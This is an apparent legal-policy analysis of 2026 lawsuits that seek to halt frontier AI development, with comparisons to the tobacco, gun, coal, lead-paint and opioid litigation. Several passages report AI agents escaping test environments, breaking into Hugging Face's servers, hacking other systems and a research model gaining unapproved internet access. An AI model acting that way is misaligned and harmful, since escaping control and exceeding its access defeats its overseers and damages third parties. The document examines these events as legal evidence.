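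State officials come closest to combining everyday harms with limits on development. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want penalties for everyday harms to ChatGPT's users and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The states request this order openly in their court papers, though attorneys general are mostly elected and may also have political motives.

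### Whether campaigners hide their aims

Other plaintiffs have been just as direct. In June 2023 the Clarkson Law Firm sued OpenAI over its use of personal data and asked the court to freeze development of its products temporarily, until the company met conditions that included setting up an independent council to approve uses of its products. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* reports that the nearly 160-page complaint cited a "catastrophic risk to humanity". The plaintiffs withdrew the suit a few months later. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a similar class action and complained that it included policy grievances that did not belong in court. Campaigners with a strong claim about everyday harm therefore have a practical reason to leave extinction out of their case, even if they have no wish to deceive.

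Some groups that began with everyday AI harms now openly seek to halt frontier development. Heat Initiative, a child-safety organisation, joined a November 2026 suit to freeze it, and its chief executive said existing protections for children would not be enough if companies lost control of their systems (Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*).

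The best evidence of concealment is a passage about federal rules in Wentworth's post. He would read every proposed rule that affected AI and send agencies comments meant to make extinction less likely, but he would "definitely not aim to pitch rulemakers on AI X-risk" and would appeal to the agencies' own objectives instead. An official who received such a comment might not learn why its author cared. Lobbyists commonly do this, and Wentworth described the plan on a public website, but it is still a milder version of the alleged concealment.

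Safety groups also choose which messages to emphasise. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that some of the videos they fund never mention the worst forecasts, and that some of their allies do not share their fears. The Future of Life Institute has paid for 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Viewers may not know the institute's views on superintelligence, although it publishes them. Ellen withheld some details of his plans on Manifund so that companies could not prepare a defence, but he explained the purpose of the lawsuits at length.

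Nobody has produced evidence that a group worried about extinction from AI secretly paid for a family's suit against a chatbot company. That is only weak reassurance, because most American courts do not require plaintiffs to disclose who is funding them. In 2016 a Florida jury awarded the wrestler Hulk Hogan $140 million against Gawker, a news website that had published part of a sex tape. The public learned only afterwards that the billionaire Peter Thiel, whom Gawker had angered years earlier, had paid about $10 million for lawsuits against it. Gawker went bankrupt and its main site closed, though a buyer kept most of its other sites running. The invasion of Hogan's privacy was real, but his suit also served Thiel's hidden aim of damaging Gawker.

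### Tobacco, guns and coal

Lawyers have run campaigns against whole industries before. Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in 1994 to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and other states followed. Private lawyers paid most of the early costs in return for a share of any recovery. Arbitrators later awarded the lawyers for Mississippi, Florida and Texas about $8 billion. Their fees depended on a settlement the companies could afford.

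The campaign against gun manufacturers came closer to the strategy that critics fear. Starting in 1998, about thirty cities and counties sued the industry over the costs of gun violence. Private law firms, including veterans of the tobacco cases, worked with lawyers from a gun-control charity. John Coale, one of the private lawyers, told The Washington Post in 2000 that legal fees alone could bankrupt the industry. Gun makers were small enough that this was plausible. Smith & Wesson, which had signed a settlement and then faced a boycott by gun owners, was sold in 2001 for $15 million plus its debts.

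Most judges rejected the cities' claims. In 2005 Congress blocked most such suits, calling them an abuse of the legal system and an attempt to get around legislatures. The cities' campaign therefore left later victims worse off, because they had to fit their claims into narrow exceptions. The families of children murdered at Sandy Hook, a Connecticut school, later won $73 million from Remington's insurers by relying on an exception for illegal marketing. AI campaigners run a similar risk if they bring weak suits that give Congress a reason to protect developers from strong ones. Ellen acknowledged that a badly prepared case could set a harmful precedent.

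The gun lawyers' strategy of burdening defendants with legal costs also works badly against frontier AI developers. If campaigners funded 100 suits and each cost a developer $3 million to defend, the total would be $300 million, or 0.6% of $50 billion in revenue.

The coal campaign was the most open about wanting to end an industry. From the early 2000s, the Sierra Club, an environmental group, fought new coal-fired power stations in court and before regulators, then pressed for old ones to close. Between 2007 and 2010 it took more than $25 million from the gas industry, mostly from the head of Chesapeake Energy, a gas company that stood to gain if coal declined. The public learned of this only in 2012. Michael Bloomberg gave the group $50 million in 2011. Coal's share of American electricity fell from about half in 2005 to about a sixth in 2023, but cheap gas caused more of that decline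 than lawsuits did.

Opponents of coal could challenge each permit a power station needed, but AI developers need no permit to train a model. Many people who helped the coal campaign had no interest in the climate and just did not want a power station near their homes. AI developers do need data centres, which require land, water and electricity, so local objections to those would resemble the coal campaign much more closely than a lawsuit over a chatbot's advice does.

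### Whether a motive bears on the merits of a claim

If PauseAI had secretly paid the stroke victim's lawyers, the jury would still have to decide whether the company took reasonable care and whether she would have avoided the stroke if she had taken her pills. PauseAI's motive would not change the answer to either question.

American law mostly takes the same view. In the 1950s Virginia tried to stop the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, from recruiting plaintiffs for school desegregation suits and supplying their lawyers. The Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that the Constitution protected this work, which is close to what Wentworth's organisation would do. In 1993 the Court held that a company that sues to hurt a competitor loses its protection from antitrust claims only if the suit is also so weak that no reasonable litigant could expect to win.

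Motives can matter in court, because federal judges can punish lawyers who file papers to harass an opponent or needlessly run up its costs. A plan to bankrupt a company through legal fees alone could therefore be improper, but judges rarely punish a lawyer for a well-founded complaint. Motives also matter when an advocate asks lawmakers to trust a prediction. Someone who would welcome the industry's collapse may understate a bill's cost, and an investor may exaggerate it.

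Opponents of halting AI development, including David Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz, also promote liability, which they prefer to regulating development. Because both PauseAI and Sacks support liability, a supporter's motives don't show whether a liability rule is sound. Supporters disagree mostly about how much liability there should be and what should accompany it.

The plaintiff has the most reason to ask about a funder's motive. Suppose a company offers a family $4 million to settle, and their lawyer thinks they have a 30% chance of winning $10 million at trial. The trial is worth $3 million to them on average, so they would probably settle. A campaigner who wants a precedent would prefer the trial, and would lose nothing personally if the jury found for the company.

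Professional rules let the family decide whether to settle, forbid the donor from interfering with the lawyer's judgement, and require the family's informed consent to the funding. But a lawyer who hopes the same donor will fund future cases may find it hard to recommend a settlement, so the family should know who is paying and what the donor wants.

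## Asking a court to halt frontier AI development

A campaigner who wants frontier development to stop gains little if a developer pays a family $10 million and carries on. An injunction would order the developer to stop, with no option to pay and continue. A New York court had to choose between these remedies in 1970, when neighbours of a cement plant near Albany sued over dust and vibration that had done them about $185,000 of damage. Closing the plant would have ended a $45 million business with more than 300 workers, so the court let the company keep operating if it paid the neighbours for their losses.

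If the court had closed the plant, the company could still have offered the neighbours a larger sum to give up the order, and they would probably have accepted. Such a settlement depends on plaintiffs who want money, and a group that believes the next AI model could kill everyone has no reason to give up an order for money.

Unlike damages, an injunction stops a project even if the expected profit exceeds the expected claims. If the company disobeys, a judge can impose mounting fines and jail the executives responsible.

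### The nonprofits' suit

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to order a halt to frontier AI development. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and the defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence, Elon Musk's AI business. The plaintiffs' lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and Tyler Whitmer of LASST, the litigation nonprofit that has followed the families' chatbot cases.

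According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the plaintiffs want two orders. One would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on the day of the complaint. The other would bar the companies from letting AI systems autonomously direct or carry out research into more capable ones. Existing products could stay on sale, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

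The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves;
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
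- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs also argue that these practices conflict with state policies of developing frontier AI safely, preventing public nuisances, and protecting computers from unauthorised access (Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under the Unfair Competition Law, so the court cannot award them instead of an order. A judge decides such claims without a jury, so the plaintiffs lack one advantage that bereaved families have in their own suits.

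Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. No defendant had filed an answer by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny. To get an order before trial, the plaintiffs would have to file a separate motion and argue it at a hearing. Nobody had reported a motion or a hearing by early December.

### Executives' warnings as evidence

The plaintiffs draw much of their evidence from the companies themselves. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance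 industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it, and these quotations will make it hard for the defendants to dismiss the danger as science fiction. But each is weaker evidence than it seems. Altman made his remark in the year he co-founded OpenAI, long before it had a product. Amodei's 25% covers AI as a whole, not Anthropic's next model, and he could consistently believe that the risk would be higher if Anthropic stopped and less careful companies continued. Anthropic's warning is about how large a disaster could be, not how likely it is, and companies that sell shares have to disclose unlikely risks too.

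The incidents are better evidence because they have already happened. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the plaintiffs mention in their opening paragraph an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, a false report to the Philadelphia police and the bypassing of a paywall around Georgia's vote-count data. According to the press reports cited for these incidents, OpenAI's or Anthropic's models were responsible. To freeze development at Google, Meta and SpaceX as well, the plaintiffs need evidence about those companies' systems, not just quotations from their leaders.

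Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but the case for this injunction much weaker. He objects that the plaintiffs treat not fully understanding a model as being unable to control it, although nobody can fully predict how aircraft or medicines will behave either. The plaintiffs could answer that regulators test aircraft and medicines before the public uses them. But that is an argument for a regulator, so it helps them more with lawmakers than in court.

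### What counts as a public nuisance in California

California law defines a nuisance as something that harms health or interferes with the use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The California Supreme Court also requires the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. An interference is unreasonable if its harm outweighs the social value of the conduct.

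Hacking can fit this definition if it threatens many computer users at once. The weighing is harder for the nonprofits, because they must compare the danger with all the possible benefits of better models, including new medicines. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided this difficulty when he sued OpenAI four days later. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state weighs the potential harm only against the social value of *unsafe testing*, which is low. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta accepts that AI has great potential if companies develop it safely.

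The plaintiffs must also show that each defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the nuisance. This is easiest to show for Hugging Face, since OpenAI ran the test from which the agents escaped. But no one can yet identify who would cause a future catastrophe. If five companies each add to a shared danger, any of them can argue that the danger would remain without its contribution.

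A private plaintiff in a public nuisance suit must have suffered a special injury, different in kind from the public's. Extinction would kill everyone, so it couldn't count as a special injury for anyone. Hugging Face could probably meet the test because the agents broke into its servers, but it isn't a plaintiff.

The nonprofits try to avoid the special-injury rule by using nuisance only to show that the companies' practices are unlawful. California's courts have long allowed plaintiffs to rely on other laws in this way. In 1998, for example, they let a private company, Stop Youth Addiction, sue a supermarket chain under the Unfair Competition Law for selling cigarettes to children, although only prosecutors could enforce the criminal ban on those sales.

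Since 2004, however, private plaintiffs suing under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property. According to EconoTimes, Irreplaceable Education Fund says it diverted resources from other work to deal with AI risks. In 2023 the state's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association, but said that money spent on the lawsuit does not count. The nonprofits therefore plausibly have the right to sue, even though their loss is trivial compared with the harm they want to prevent.

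### Lead paint and opioids

The strongest California precedent for a nuisance claim against a whole product is a lead paint case. Santa Clara County sued the manufacturers in 2000, and other cities and counties joined. In 2014, a judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion to remove lead from homes. The appeals court upheld their liability in 2017 because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it poisoned children. It limited the order to homes built before 1951, which cut the amount to about $400 million, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

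The companies' knowledge of the danger mattered in the lead paint case, and AI executives have publicly acknowledged the dangers of AI. But in that case children had already been poisoned, the plaintiffs were public bodies, and federal regulators had banned lead paint from homes decades earlier. The court ordered the companies to pay for cleaning up old paint and did not have to decide whether to stop a new product.

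The Oklahoma Supreme Court took a narrower view of nuisance. In 2019 a trial judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million over its marketing of opioids. The higher court reversed the judgment in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not cover making and selling lawful products, and that the company could not control its drugs after selling them. It left the opioid problem to the legislature and the executive.

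AI companies would have trouble relying on the Oklahoma court's point about control, because they run most of their models on their own servers and no customer had bought the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The court's deference to elected officials would help them more, although a California judge need not follow its ruling.

### Stopping a harm that has not happened

A judge can act before anyone is hurt. The village of Wilsonville, Illinois, sued to close a chemical-waste landfill that sat above an old coal mine and had not yet injured anyone. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to shut the site and dig up the waste, because experts had shown that serious harm was highly probable. California courts require evidence of a realistic prospect that the harmful conduct will occur, and the plaintiff's fears are not enough.

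Two men who sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes particles together to study them, could not supply such evidence. They sued in Hawaii in March 2008, fearing that the collider might create a black hole or some other object that would destroy the Earth. The trial judge dismissed the case that September because the US government's share of the cost was too small to make the project subject to American environmental law. In 2010 an appeals court upheld the dismissal, holding that a speculative fear was not an injury and that the US government did not control the collider.

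Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint in 2010, and its reasoning applies well to AI. It held that even someone who fears the end of the world must explain coherently how the experiment could cause it.

Without that requirement, the size of an extinction can outweigh every other consideration. At Weil's figure of $80 quadrillion for human extinction, a freeze that cost the companies $100 billion would be worth ordering if it cut the chance of extinction by slightly more than one in a million. Almost anybody could allege a risk that large about almost any new technology. Judges therefore ask whether the danger is real before they weigh the costs.

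The AI plaintiffs are in a much better position than the collider's opponents. Physicists at the collider had studied the feared dangers and found none, while several AI executives say publicly that AI's dangers are real. AI agents have also escaped their test environments, which is the first step in one of the feared scenarios. The later steps, from escape to mass death, remain disputed. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' scepticism about such claims.

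A California judge deciding whether to issue an order before trial would consider how likely the plaintiffs are to win and which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. The state has two advantages over the nonprofits. If officials enforcing a law show that they will probably win, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. Public bodies are also exempt from posting a bond, which private plaintiffs must usually do to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. A realistic bond for halting five frontier developers would be billions of dollars, which no nonprofit could afford.

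California used the presumption against Uber and Lyft. In August 2020 a San Francisco judge ordered them, before any trial, to stop treating their drivers as independent contractors. The companies threatened to suspend service in the state. The order was on hold while they appealed. They lost, but within weeks voters passed a measure that exempted them. So a court can order a large industry to change its business under the statute the nonprofits use, but voters can override the order.

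A judge who took the AI danger seriously could order something short of a freeze. In 1974 a federal judge closed a Minnesota iron-ore plant that was dumping potentially cancer-causing fibres into Lake Superior. An appeals court reopened it two days later. The appeals court later held that the risk, though uncertain, justified making the company stop the dumping, but only after it had a reasonable time to build another way to dispose of the waste. In an AI case, a judge might similarly order a company to fix the test environments by a certain date and to halt if it failed.

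### Likely defences

The defendants will probably argue that an order against developing and releasing models violates the First Amendment by blocking speech in advance, a kind of order to which courts are especially hostile. In 1979 a federal judge nevertheless stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. AI companies have a weaker free-speech claim than the magazine did, since training a model and running it as an agent look more like conduct than publication. Meta's claim would be stronger if the order stopped it from publishing model weights.

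Federal law can also displace state nuisance claims, but Congress has passed no general AI law that would conflict with these claims. The companies could cite the White House accord they signed in September, in which they agreed to outside safety checks. But EconoTimes notes that the accord has no mandatory timeline or penalty, and a voluntary agreement does not normally override state law.

The developers' best defence is probably that elected lawmakers should make this decision. California courts have refused to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complicated questions of economic policy. The legislature has already considered frontier AI, and its 2025 law requires companies to disclose their safety practices but does not require them to halt development. The plaintiff in an earlier suit, described in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, sued after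 his bills failed in Hawaii's legislature. A judge may see that suit as an attempt to get around the legislature.

The plaintiffs reply that their request is not new. Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, wants the court to "apply existing law", according to the press release printed by Orlando Advocate. This puts investors who prefer existing law to regulation in an awkward position, because existing law includes nuisance claims and injunctions. Still, using an old rule to set national technology policy is different from applying it to one leaking landfill, and a trial judge would be reluctant to set that policy alone.

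A judge would also have to write an order that the companies could follow. That would be hard, because a new model might be better at biology and worse at programming than the old one, and a change that makes a model safer may also make it more useful. The second order, on AI-directed research, would be as hard to write, because engineers already use AI for much of their coding and the judge would have to say at what point the AI has begun to direct the work.

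### Delaying a release through a review requirement

The most successful lawsuits against a feared new technology did not require a judge to decide whether the technology was dangerous. In 1983, University of California scientists planned to spray potato plants with bacteria they had genetically altered to reduce frost damage. The activist Jeremy Rifkin and his allies sued the National Institutes of Health, which had approved the experiment, for failing to study its environmental effects properly.

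Judge John Sirica stopped the experiment in May 1984 and barred the agency from approving others like it. The next year an appeals court upheld the ban on the experiment until the agency had done a proper assessment, but lifted the ban on approving others. After further reviews and local opposition, the bacteria were sprayed outdoors in April 1987, more than three years late. The tests did no apparent harm, and genetic engineering later became a large industry.

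That strategy depended on a federal law that requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. No agency approves the training of an AI model, so campaigners have no decision to challenge. If Congress introduced a licence for frontier models, opponents could challenge each licence in court, which would make it easier to delay a model. The lawsuits would still probably delay it by months or years rather than stop it for good.

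### How an everyday case could halt development

A case about ordinary injuries can turn into one about frontier development, as Florida's suit did. In June 2026 the Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over harms such as children's addiction to ChatGPT. It asked the court to end the practices at issue "in the State of Florida" and to find that selling and marketing ChatGPT there was a public nuisance, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. In September it asked the judge to bar new OpenAI models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in November.

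After that request, OpenAI told reporters that it had paused training its most capable models. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI attributes the pause to a research model having gained limited internet access, rather than to Florida's request, and says that the pause ended on 1 October.

| Plaintiff | Order sought | Effect on new frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Four nonprofits | No more capable systems, and no research directed by AI | Halt at five companies |
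| Florida | No new OpenAI models without outside oversight | Halt at OpenAI until outsiders approve |
| Eight other states | No self-improving OpenAI models unless aligned with human values | Possibly a long halt to such models, since nobody has a reliable test for alignment |
| California | Safer practices, surrender of profits, and penalties | Delay at most |
| James Gates | Damages, an injunction and algorithmic disgorgement | Depends on which models the order covers |

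The penalties California seeks would cost OpenAI relatively little. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted all of the roughly 17,600 actions that the agents allegedly took against Hugging Face and held both named defendants responsible, the penalty would be $88 million, less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. OpenAI's spokesman complained that the suit singles the company out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

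James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. The Arabic-language news site Elbadil reports that he wants damages, an injunction and an unusual remedy called "algorithmic disgorgement". Disgorgement normally means giving up the profits of wrongdoing, but the algorithmic form requires a company to delete a model it built through wrongdoing.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) developed the remedy of algorithm deletion for cases about data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested Facebook users' data for political advertising, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. In 2022 the diet company WW had to destroy algorithms built with children's data. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete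 images and algorithms from a security system that had wrongly marked customers as shoplifters.

Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and did not contest its order, and the other companies settled, so none of these cases tested the remedy against a company that fought it. The models were also small compared with ChatGPT. In most of the cases the company had obtained its data improperly, whereas Gates complains about what a chatbot said to his wife. A judge who agreed with him would more naturally order OpenAI to detect and end conversations about planned violence, which Elbadil also mentions as a possible result.

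If a court ordered OpenAI to delete only a 2025 model in Gates's case, the company would lose little, because newer models have replaced it. A more broadly worded order could cover those newer models too. The FTC's order against Everalbum covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the tainted data. Developers often train new models partly on the output of older ones, so similar wording in Gates's case might cover every later ChatGPT model. A company facing even a small chance of that would pay a great deal to settle.

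Copyright cases offer a firmer basis for deleting models, because federal law lets judges order the destruction of infringing copies. The New York Times has asked for the destruction of OpenAI models that contain its articles. But when Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle with authors, it agreed to destroy its pirated copies of books and kept its models. Like most injured people, authors who want payment have little reason to insist on deletion if a company offers enough money.

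### Orders that reach beyond one state

An injunction binds a company wherever it operates, so a judge with authority over a developer can forbid it to train a model anywhere. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California, which gives the San Francisco court clear authority over them. OpenAI, for example, could not avoid an injunction by training in a Texas data centre. SpaceX is based in Texas, so it has a better argument that the court lacks authority over its work outside California.

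Florida's position is weaker. Its courts can regulate what OpenAI sells to Floridians, but OpenAI will argue that Florida has no authority over research in California on a model that no Floridian has used. The Supreme Court has said that one state may not punish a company for conduct that was lawful where it took place. But in 2023 it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in tiny pens, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Florida could therefore probably ban sales of a new model within its borders, but it would find it much harder to stop OpenAI from training one.

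Companies might resist a general freeze less strongly than one aimed at them alone. Several of their leaders have backed an industry-wide slowdown. AI users in Florida and California then accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by agreeing to "pace the frontier" (Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). Obeying a contested court order would carry much less antitrust risk, because it would not be a private agreement between rivals. Settling the nonprofits' suit by agreeing to a freeze would be riskier, because customers could call the settlement another illegal deal.

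An American court order would not bind Chinese developers, or American developers that nobody had sued. The best Chinese models whose weights anyone can download are only months behind the leading American models. If the nonprofits won a two-year freeze, those models could overtake the frozen ones, and the nonprofits would have to sue each new American leader. The defendants would also ask the judge to lift the order, arguing that it no longer kept anybody safe.
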